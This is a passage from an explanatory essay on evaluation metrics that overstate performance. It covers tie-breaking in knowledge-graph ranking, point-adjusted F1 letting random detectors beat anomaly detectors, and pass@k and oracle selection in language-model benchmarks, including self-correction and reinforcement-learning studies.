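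Berrendorf and colleagues recommended the same quantity as Fink but called it the "realistic rank". They preferred it because, unlike random tie-breaking, it gives the same result on every run. They also proposed rescaling the mean rank so that a perfect model gets 1 and a model with random or constant scores gets 0. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, had already worked out how to average a measure over all possible orders of tied documents.

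### How far the correction spread

Other groups took up the correction quickly. Clouatre and colleagues broke ties at random in 2020 and compared their model with the corrected scores instead of the published ones. *RNNLogic* (2020), on learning logical rules for knowledge graphs, cites Sun and colleagues and averages each measure over every possible order of the tied candidates. *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (2021), *Ruleformer* (2022) and *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) break ties at random. These examples are not a survey of the field. Several of them concern rule learners, for which ties are a routine problem.

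The old numbers still appeared in later work. *Modelling Multi-relations for Convolutional-based Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) lists Hits@10 on FB15k-237 as 59.3% for CapsE and 53.2% for ConvKB. Rossi and colleagues had measured 35.6% and 41.5%, respectively, with average ranks. The same table takes its figures for two other models from Rossi and colleagues, so the paper was already using a source that contained the corrected values.

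Johnson and colleagues broke ties at random for their own model but took most rival scores from the original papers. One of these was an MRR of 0.34 on FB15k-237 for DRUM, a rule learner from 2019. *RNNLogic* had re-run DRUM with its own treatment of ties and got 0.238. Most of that difference of about 0.1 probably comes from rule length rather than ties. *Ruleformer* re-scored DRUM with random tie-breaking and got 0.225 when rules could have two steps, close to *RNNLogic*'s figure, and 0.328 when they could have three. The three-step result is only about 0.015 below the 0.343 that *Theoretical Rule-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Connectivity Dependency Discovery* (2020) quotes for DRUM, which leaves little room for an effect from ties, especially since scores also vary between runs.

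The correction was a small change in code, and it barely changed the scores of most established models. Sun and colleagues re-evaluated TuckER, RotatE and ConvE and got MRRs that differed from the published ones by at most 0.005 on FB15k-237 and at most about 0.014 on WN18RR. Rossi and colleagues found no significant difference between tie rules for 13 of the 16 models they tested. Researchers could therefore adopt the stricter rule and still compare their results with most of the earlier literature. This may be why the correction caught on faster than the case against point adjustment, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The fault was also unusually easy to demonstrate, since anyone could check that a constant output got a perfect score.

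## 2021–2022: Random scores beat the best anomaly detectors

A constant output scored well under the lenient ranking formula, but it scores poorly under point adjustment. A detector that gives every point the same rating must flag all of them or none, and if 5% of points are anomalous, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.095, with or without adjustment. With point adjustment and a suitable threshold, random numbers can reach 0.95 on data with the same share of anomalies.

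Two groups published this result in September 2021. Kim and colleagues, led from Seoul National University, derived it mathematically and compared random numbers with seven well-known detectors. Garg, Zhang and colleagues came across it while looking for a scoring rule for their own large comparison, *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*.

### Why random numbers win

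Suppose that a detector ignores the data and gives each time point a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It flags the points whose number is above a threshold δ. Any one point stays below the threshold with probability δ. A segment of L anomalous points escapes detection only if all L numbers stay below it, which happens with probability δ^L. In every other case, point adjustment counts the whole segment as detected, so the expected adjusted recall is

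R = 1 − δ^L

For precision, let γ be the prevalence. After adjustment, true positives make up a share γR of all time points. Normal points make up 1 − γ, and the detector flags a share 1 − δ of them, so false positives make up (1 − γ)(1 − δ). Precision is therefore

P = γR / (γR + (1 − γ)(1 − δ))

This is the form in the appendix of Kim and colleagues' paper. Their main text divides δ^L by γ, apparently by mistake. In *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, Gim and Min (2023) reach the same formulas as the appendix.

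If 5% of points are anomalous, the anomalous segment is 1,000 points long and the threshold is 0.995, a random detector flags one point in 200. The chance that it flags nothing in the segment is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007. With adjustment, recall is 0.993, precision is 0.91 and F1 is 0.95. Without adjustment, the same flags have a recall of 0.005, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.01.

The result depends heavily on the length of the segment. On the server data from the OmniAnomaly paper, segments average 90 points, and random numbers with a threshold of 0.98 would get about 0.76. The table gives the results for four lengths, all at a prevalence of 5%:

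| Segment length | Threshold | Adjusted recall | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 | Plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 90 points | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 points | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 points | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Longer segments allow a higher threshold, because the detector needs only one random score above it per segment. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, so adjusted F1 rises, but plain F1 falls towards zero.

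Random scores do well because point adjustment counts every point in an anomaly as detected if any one of them is flagged, but counts false alarms one point at a time. In a series of 100,000 points with five anomalies of 1,000 points each, the random detector flags about 500 points at a threshold of 0.995, of which 25 are in anomalies and 475 are normal. The adjustment increases the correct flags from 25 to nearly 5,000 and leaves the 475 false ones unchanged. Precision rises from 0.05 to 0.91, although 19 out of 20 of the detector's original flags are false.

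Doshi, Abudalou and Yilmaz (2022), in *Reward Once, Penalize Once*, extended the calculation to segments of different lengths. If the detector flags each point at random with probability p, a segment of M points adds M × (1 − (1 − p)^M) to the expected number of true positives. Longer segments are more likely to be hit, and they add more true positives when they are. Random numbers can therefore score highly on a dataset with a few very long anomalies, even if they miss most of the short ones.

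### Random numbers against trained detectors

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on the five most widely used datasets. SWaT and WADI come from the small-scale water plants described earlier, MSL comes from a NASA Mars rover, SMAP comes from a NASA satellite, and SMD is the server data. The seven detectors were published between 2018 and 2021 and included OmniAnomaly, USAD, THOC and GDN, which learns how sensors relate to one another. Kim and colleagues used the best scores from the original papers or from an earlier reproduction, and ran the published code where they found no score. For every method, including the random one, they used the threshold that gave the best result.

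They added three baselines. The first gives each point a random anomaly score. The second uses the size of the input as the score, so points with larger sensor values are rated more abnormal. The third is a small, untrained neural network with random weights.

| Dataset | Best trained detector, adjusted F1 | Random numbers, adjusted F1 | Best trained detector, plain F1 | Untrained network, plain F1 | Random numbers, plain F1 |
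|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.466 | 0.080 |

Under point adjustment, random numbers beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The margin on MSL was only 0.004, but even a tie would be a serious failure for a score meant to separate skill from noise. On SMD, the fifth dataset, three of the seven detectors beat random numbers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SMD's short segments and low prevalence, which by their formula limit random numbers to a score of roughly 0.8.

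Garg and colleagues found the same pattern with different data and code. They compared a random detector with the best method in their study, a set of simple neural networks that each reconstruct one sensor's readings. The random detector had an adjusted F1 above 0.6 on all seven datasets and beat the best method on three, scoring 0.917 against 0.869 on SWaT, 0.961 against 0.957 on WADI, and 0.986 against 0.970 on SKAB, a water circulation dataset. It won on WADI by flagging 0.17% of the points, or about 294, of which only about 17 would normally fall in an anomaly. Using the labels to choose the threshold also helped, because it selected the cut-off at which the random scores happened to give the highest adjusted F1.

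Random scores can do well even without that help. Doshi and colleagues flagged each point with a probability of 1%. On four of five datasets, they reported a higher adjusted F1 than any of 11 published detectors. On the fifth, SMAP, they reported 0.965, against 0.967 for the best detector. Their figure of 0.934 on SMD looks too high. According to Kim and colleagues, 4.21% of the points in that dataset are anomalous. At that rate, flagging 1% of the normal points limits the adjusted F1 to about 0.90, even if the detector hits every anomalous segment. Their figure for SWaT, 0.962, agrees with the formula.

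A random detector can still score poorly if its threshold is badly chosen. Gim and Min got an adjusted F1 of only 0.453 with random numbers on SWaT. The formula gives this score when the detector flags about a third of the points, which produces too many false alarms for the adjustment to offset.

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment three years later in *Position* (2024) and got 0.963 for random predictions on SWaT, ahead of six deep-learning detectors. They also tested four blood-pressure recordings with short artificial anomalies. Random predictions scored 0.941 on a recording with 111 anomalous points and 0.151 on one with 12, which fits the dependence on anomaly length. But they scored 0.488 on a recording with only 10 anomalous points, so the scores on very short anomalies are erratic, and each is an average of only five runs. Sarfraz and colleagues write that they flagged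 each point with probability 0.5, but that would have given an adjusted F1 of only about a third on SWaT, so they must have flagged points at a much lower rate.

### What the plain scores revealed

Random numbers can beat a trained detector on the adjusted score even when the detector has skill. On SWaT, GDN has a plain F1 of 0.810 and random numbers have 0.216, but random numbers get the higher adjusted score. On MSL and SMAP, the plain scores give less evidence of skill. With the best threshold, random numbers get almost exactly the plain F1 of a detector that flags every point. On MSL this is 0.190, and the seven trained detectors score between 0.190 and 0.217. On SMAP it is 0.227, and OmniAnomaly also scores 0.227. The trained detectors' adjusted scores on these two datasets are mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so a reader would have thought that the detectors worked.

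Kim and colleagues also checked whether adjusted and plain F1 rank methods similarly. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of methods and is 1 if two measures always agree on which is better, −1 if they always disagree and near 0 if agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.07 on SWaT and 0.43 on WADI. Pearson correlation, which also takes account of the distances between scores, was −0.59 and 0.41. These figures cover only five trained detectors and three baselines. The random baseline lowers the agreement because it has the highest adjusted score and the lowest plain one. For the five trained detectors alone, the scores in the paper give a Kendall correlation of about 0.4 on SWaT. This weakens the case that adjustment misranks real detectors, although three of their ten pairs still change order.

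The untrained network was a more serious challenge to the detectors themselves, because its results don't depend on point adjustment. Its plain F1 was higher than the trained detector's in 25 of the 35 combinations of detector and dataset, and some of the ten losses were by less than 0.01. Kim and colleagues write that GDN beat the baselines on every dataset, but in their table it is slightly behind on MSL, with 0.217 against 0.236 for the untrained network and 0.239 for scoring by the size of the input.

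An untrained network does well because its small random weights produce outputs close to zero. Its reconstruction error is then nearly equal to the size of the input, so it gives high ratings when a sensor value jumps. Many anomalies in these datasets are such jumps, so the network's output carries information about them, unlike random numbers. Its high scores suggest that training added little on these datasets, but they don't show that plain F1 is too lenient.

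Garg and colleagues' results on SKAB show a similar problem. Anomalies make up 36.7% of the data, so flagging everything gives a plain F1 of 0.537, and their best detector scored 0.5375.

### A score that random flags can guarantee

In *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023), Sehili and Zhang, researchers at the Chinese technology company Huawei, calculated how reliably random flags succeed. Their method flags α points at random, without using any ratings.

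Let r be the prevalence, and suppose that all the anomalous points form one segment of length A. The chance that every flag misses the segment is (1 − r)^α. Otherwise at least one flag hits, so the adjustment counts all A points as detected and recall is 1. At most α − 1 flags are then false alarms. It follows that

adjusted F1 ≥ 2A / (2A + α − 1), with probability 1 − (1 − r)^α

With 26 random flags, a 50-point anomalous segment and a prevalence of 10%, the adjusted F1 has about a 93.5% chance of being at least 0.80. With 50 flags and a 500-point segment, it has a more than 99% chance of being at least 0.95. More flags make a hit more likely but lower the minimum score that a hit guarantees, while a longer segment raises that minimum.

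The real datasets have many segments, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. Sehili and Zhang tested the method on them by flagging 1,000 random points. The average adjusted F1 was about 0.95 on SWaT and WADI and 0.98 on PSM, a dataset from eBay's servers. On WADI, about 57 of the 1,000 flags would land on anomalies, enough to hit most of the segments and nearly all the long ones. The other 943 count as false alarms, but they are far outnumbered by the nearly 10,000 points that the adjustment credits as detected.

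SWaT is even easier to exploit, because one of its anomalies lasts about 35,000 points, while the median anomaly lasts 450. That anomaly contains around two-thirds of all anomalous points. A detector that raised only one alert, during that anomaly, would miss every other attack on the plant but still have an adjusted F1 of nearly 0.8.

Sehili and Zhang then ran Anomaly Transformer, the highly rated 2022 model described earlier, on this dataset. At the threshold that maximized its adjusted F1, it scored 0.97. It flagged 4,097 points over about five days, at almost regular intervals averaging 110 seconds. It hit all 35 anomalies, but 3,624 of the flags were false alarms. The other 11.5% landed on anomalous points, which made up 12% of the data, so by that measure the flags were no more accurate than random ones.

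They also got essentially the same high scores from untrained versions of Anomaly Transformer and another recent detector, NCAD. When they instead chose the threshold that gave the best plain F1, both models did about as well on SWaT, WADI and PSM as a detector that flags every point. Principal component analysis, a much older linear method, had a plain F1 of 0.810 on SWaT, compared with 0.214 for Anomaly Transformer.

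The evidence on Anomaly Transformer is mixed. Sarfraz and colleagues report a plain F1 of 0.765 on a version of SWaT with a tenth as many points, while Gim and Min report 0.217 on the full version. The model may pick up something useful under some settings. But its adjusted score was above 0.9 in all three studies, so a user could not have told from that score whether the plain F1 was closer to 0.765 or 0.217.

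### The complaint about the datasets

A year before these results, two researchers had already argued that much of the progress in this field was an illusion, for a different reason. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, mostly left scoring rules aside and examined the data. They found four faults in the popular benchmarks:

- Many anomalies are trivially easy to find.
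- Anomalies are far too common, or too close together.
- Some labels are wrong.
- Anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, so a detector that always flags the last point has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh called a problem trivial if one line of standard code could solve it. Their lines mostly flag a point when the jump from the previous value is unusually large. On a benchmark from Yahoo, such lines solved 316 of 367 series, or 86.1%, and for 193 of them a fixed cut-off on the size of the jump was enough. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings separately for each series, which is a form of oracle selection. The experiment therefore shows that a simple rule exists for most of the series, but not that someone without the labels would have found it.

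The evidence on labels doesn't depend on such a search. A widely used record of taxi demand in New York has five labeled anomalies, including the city's marathon, which Wu and Keogh attribute to the clocks changing on the same day. They count at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day and street protests, so a detector that flagged them would have lost points for false alarms.

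Their complaint is separate from the one about point adjustment, and fixing one problem would leave the other. Kim and colleagues argue that better datasets can't show whether a method has improved if the evaluation is unsound. But the two faults make each other worse. In a few of the NASA series, a single anomalous region covers more than half of the test data. If that region is the only anomaly, one flag placed at random has a better than even chance of landing in it, and if it does, point adjustment gives a perfect F1 of 1.

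Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon the Yahoo, NASA and server benchmarks, and a fourth from the company Numenta. They released a replacement in which every test series has exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to locate the anomaly, so each answer is right or wrong and the score is plain accuracy. Sehili and Zhang agreed with most of the criticism but disputed part of the argument about anomaly density. They argued that a test needs many varied anomalies to show whether a detector generalizes, and that deliberately attacking a test plant, as the makers of SWaT and WADI did, is a reasonable way to get them.

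### The case for the rule, and counting events instead

Supporters of point adjustment have a fair argument that plain F1 is also a poor measure of a detector's usefulness to operators. Gim and Min, who worked on monitoring at the Korean internet company Kakao, constructed an example in which a detector raises an alert as soon as an anomaly begins and then flags little else. It gets a plain F1 of 0.222 and an adjusted F1 of 0.933. Kim and colleagues also thought plain F1 could underestimate detectors, because some stretches labeled as anomalous in SWaT look much like normal operation.

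*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still makes the practical argument, reporting adjusted F1 because a single industrial fault often affects many consecutive time points. It acknowledges that the rule can overestimate performance, and also reports plain F1 and PA%K, a variant that adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged a minimum share of it.

But the argument only supports giving full credit for finding an event, meaning the fault or attack behind an anomalous segment. It doesn't justify counting that event as 1,000 successes. Sehili and Zhang identify the error as a switch from events in the justification to points in the count of true positives. They argue that if what matters is finding the event, the evaluator should count one true positive for each event found.

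In the earlier example, with five anomalies in 100,000 points, the random detector finds all five and raises about 475 false alarms. If each event and each false alarm counts once, its precision is about 0.01 and its F1 is about 0.02. A detector that found four of the five anomalies and raised one false alarm would get an F1 of 0.80, however few points it flagged in each anomaly. This scoring meets the operators' objection to plain F1 without rewarding random detection.

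Long anomalies should arguably count for more, because they tend to be more serious. Si, Li and colleagues (2024) accept this in *TimeSeriesBench*, and their view has some authority because Dan Pei co-wrote both their paper and the one that introduced point adjustment. They still hold that one alert per anomaly is enough, but object that the original rule is too forgiving of false alarms, each of which takes up the operator's time. Their preferred version weights an anomaly of k points by ln(k + e), where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. An anomaly of 1,000 points then counts about five times as much as an anomaly of one point, instead of 1,000 times as much.

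The segment-wise rule described at the start also counts events, but it gives a perfect score to a detector that flags everything. Garg and colleagues avoided this by counting events for recall but points for precision, so every false flag lowers precision. Under point adjustment, random numbers had won on both SWaT and WADI. Under this rule, they scored 0.12 and 0.13, while the team's best detector scored 0.70 and 0.53.

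## 2019–2026: Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, much as point adjustment counts a whole anomaly as detected if any of its points is flagged. Researchers first used pass@k for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, where a user can often test several candidates and keep one that works. They later applied it to mathematics and general reasoning, where usually only the answer key can identify the right attempt.

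An early version of this convention appeared in *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs of about 15 lines. The system generated many translations of each line, then searched through combinations of them, compiling each program and running it on a few public tests. It stopped when a program passed all of these or the budget of trials ran out. As a safeguard, it had to submit a single final program, which also had to pass hidden tests. With a budget of 100 trials, it succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, compared with about 25% when it used only its top translation of every line. Because the system used only the public tests to choose its program, a user with the same tests could have had the same success.

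Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made pass@k a standard. They introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wanted to judge programs by what they do, because two correct programs can share little text. They describe Kulal and colleagues' measure as pass@k, although *SPoC* itself calls it the success rate under a budget of trials. Their own version runs all k programs on the tests that decide the score and counts a problem as solved if any program passes, with no hidden tests and no final choice of program. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

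### The formula and its estimator

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex program passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these scores:

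| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The model is the same in every column. Its score more than doubles because the evaluator allows more attempts, so two pass@k figures are comparable only if k is the same.

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator could make k attempts per problem and check whether any of them works, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem instead. If c of n attempts are correct, they calculate

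pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of these groups that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula, which gives 0.67 for the rate of 0.2 here, produces a biased estimate. For example, if p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two attempts, the observed success rate is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The formula then gives 0, 0.75 and 1, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, and their weighted average is the correct 0.75.

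The choice of k also affects how developers set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Programs generated at a higher temperature are worse on average but more varied, and pass@100 counts a task as solved even if 99 of the 100 programs fail.

### Who picks the successful attempt

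Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledged that pass@k has a weakness, which is that it scores a model as if an oracle that knew the tests had picked the best of its k programs. Tests serve as that oracle for a programmer who has already written them and can run 100 candidates, but someone using an autocomplete tool has no tests and wants one suggestion.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) tested Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct stand-alone functions. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. It solved 44.5% when one of the 100 programs was chosen without the tests, by taking the one with the highest average probability per token under the model (a token is a word or piece of a word). Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having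 the tests.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) defines the **generation-verification gap** as pass@k minus the success rate of the method used to select an answer. For Codex-S, pass@k is 77.5% and selection by probability succeeds 44.5% of the time, so the gap is 33 percentage points. On that 33% of problems, a user without tests would have received a broken program even though the model had also written a working one.

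The gap disappears when a real checker exists. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a mathematician can have a model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that with perfect checking, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, can match one nearly nine times its size on two mathematics benchmarks. One of them, MiniF2F, asks for formal proofs, which any user can check with Lean. The other, MATH500, asks for final answers, so perfect checking requires the answer key.

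Their own method, Weaver, combines the ratings of many imperfect checkers, such as judge models, and is designed to find good weights for them without the full answer key. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing the answers, it reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, an improvement of 14.5% over the model's first answers and 13.5% over majority voting, which selects the most common answer. A user could get this gain, but the experiments also show how easily oracle selection can return when the checkers are weighted. When the researchers used the true answers to set the weights, they beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When they had true answers for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of the weighted combinations dropped by 20.1% on average.

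Some evaluators want to know only whether a model can ever succeed, as in tests of dangerous capabilities, where an attacker may need just one success. Pass@k, which at least has the number of attempts in its name, also differs from best-of-N reporting, in which a team runs a whole benchmark several times and publishes the highest score.

### Self-correction that stopped at the right answer

Research on self-correction also used the answer key to select answers, but less visibly. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer for mistakes and then answers again. Two papers from 2023, by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues, reported large gains from such loops. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that both teams had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as the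 two matched.

A loop of this kind cannot lower the score. It never gives the model a chance to spoil a right answer, and every wrong answer gets another try. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with up to two rounds of correction, then let the models decide for themselves whether to change their answers. They used GSM8K (school-level word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts):

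| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After correction, loop stopped by the true answer | After two rounds without the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

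Every gain became a loss. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test and the HotpotQA figures from 100, so small differences in those figures mean little, but the fall from 75.8% to 41.8% is based on 1,221 questions.

CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing can also correct many wrong answers. If a guesser replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, it would be right a quarter of the time in the first round and, if still wrong, a third of the time in the second, so two rounds would correct half of the errors. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, this would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Starting from GPT-4's, it would give 91.0%, more than the 85.5% that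 GPT-4 reached by reviewing its work. The reported improvement on this test is therefore no evidence that the models could find their own mistakes.

Guessing explains much less of the gain on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. But a loop that stops at the right answer is still pass@3 with review instructions between the attempts. To show that the reviewing helped, an experiment would have to compare the loop with three independent attempts scored against the same answers.

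Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for debate, a method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate needs no answer key, but it uses many responses. On GSM8K, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one response and 83.0% after a debate that used nine. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, so voting gave a user a larger real gain than debate for the same number of responses.

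These results are from 2023 models and may not hold for later ones. They also aren't a reason to doubt correction that uses outside evidence. Huang and colleagues recommend using unit tests, search engines or calculators when available, because users have access to them too.

### What guessing earns

The formula for pass@k also gives the score of a system with no skill. If a question has m equally likely answers, a guesser is right with probability 1/m on each attempt. Competition mathematics offers a natural example, because the answers on AIME, an American contest that AI researchers use heavily, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table gives the expected score of blind guessing:

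| Possible answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 | Pass@128 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 12% | 64% |

On a four-option test, pass@16 is almost uninformative because random guessing would solve nearly every question. On AIME, guessing would solve very few problems with 16 attempts at each, but nearly two-thirds with 1,024.

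Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that can rule out most of the candidates, perhaps because the answer must be even and below 100, will find the right one sooner, while a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer may never find it. The table therefore shows how high a score has to be before a reader can rule out luck, but it doesn't estimate how much of a model's score is luck.

Requiring repeated success has the opposite effect. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten at about one in ten million. By the same arithmetic, the chance of at least six right answers is 0.6%, and of at least one, 89%.

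### Base models overtake their trained versions

In 2025 pass@k became the main evidence in a dispute over what reinforcement learning does to language models. A base model has learned only to continue text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at problems with known answers, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. This method produced much of the progress in reasoning models, and many researchers believed it taught the models new ways to reason.

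*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their own base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models with strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind with more attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

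Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could solve a wider range of problems than the trained models. They argued that training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but also makes some of its rarer solutions disappear. They called the set of problems a model can solve its "reasoning boundary" and measured it with pass@k at large k.

They saw that guessing could undermine this interpretation, so among other checks they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound solutions to 23. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved seven. One was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had a sound solution. The trained model solved six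 and had sound solutions to four. Base models can evidently reason their way to some answers they rarely reach. But these counts are too small and too close to confirm that the base model's range is wider, since the two models solved the same number of these problems on one test and differed by one on the other.

The programming results are better evidence against luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The curves for code showed the same pattern as those for mathematics, and so did the curves for problems with pictures, from which Yue and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions. However, the programming and picture comparisons started from models that already had some training to follow instructions or to reason, rather than from pure base models.

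Another possible explanation is that trained models produce less varied output, so 100 attempts may amount to only a few different ones. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training does not always lower pass@k, however. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's.

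### Setting a minimum success rate

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, objected that pass@k at large k is a poor measure of which problems a model can solve. If the chance of success on a problem is above zero, pass@k reaches 1 with enough attempts. One of their test sets, on probability, has only 30 different answers, and the base model had a pass@k of 1 on it with 8,192 attempts per problem.

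The proposed metric Cover@τ is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ (tau) of the attempts are right. Suppose that model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@10 is 0.999 for A and 0.5 for B, which makes A look far better. Cover@0.2 also ranks A higher, with 1 for A and 0.5 for B, but Cover@0.8 ranks B higher, with 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

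Dragoi and colleagues also proved how the two measures are related. Write G(τ) for Cover@τ. Then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

The proof starts with a single problem, for which pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is zero when p is zero and grows at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1) as p rises. Integrating that rate from 0 to p and averaging over the problems gives the formula. Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights that depend on k. When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. When k is 128, thresholds below 0.02 get 92% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model is right at least once or twice in a hundred attempts.

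To see what difference this makes, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model with five methods of reinforcement learning. They tested the results on OMEGA, a set of generated mathematics problems, using problems unlike those in training. These are averages over five kinds of problem:

| Training method | Pass@1 (%) | Cover@0.2 (%) | Cover@0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
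| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

KL-Cov, which is designed to keep a model's output varied during training, is first in every column, but the order behind it changes. GSPO is third by pass@1, fifth by Cover@0.2 and second by Cover@0.8. On a separate task, integration problems from the Reasoning Gym collection, GRPO is first by pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third by Cover@0.8, where KL-Cov leads by 56.3% to 48.7%. Some of the gaps on OMEGA are a point or less, so the rankings they decide could easily change in another training run.

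The starting model matters more for the dispute. It is last in all three columns, and it solves only 1.1% of the problems at least 80% of the time. On the probability problems, however, it overtook the trained models on pass@k at large k. Cover@τ also ranked it higher at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had already dropped sharply at 0.025. Its wider range was mostly problems it got right less than once in 40 attempts.

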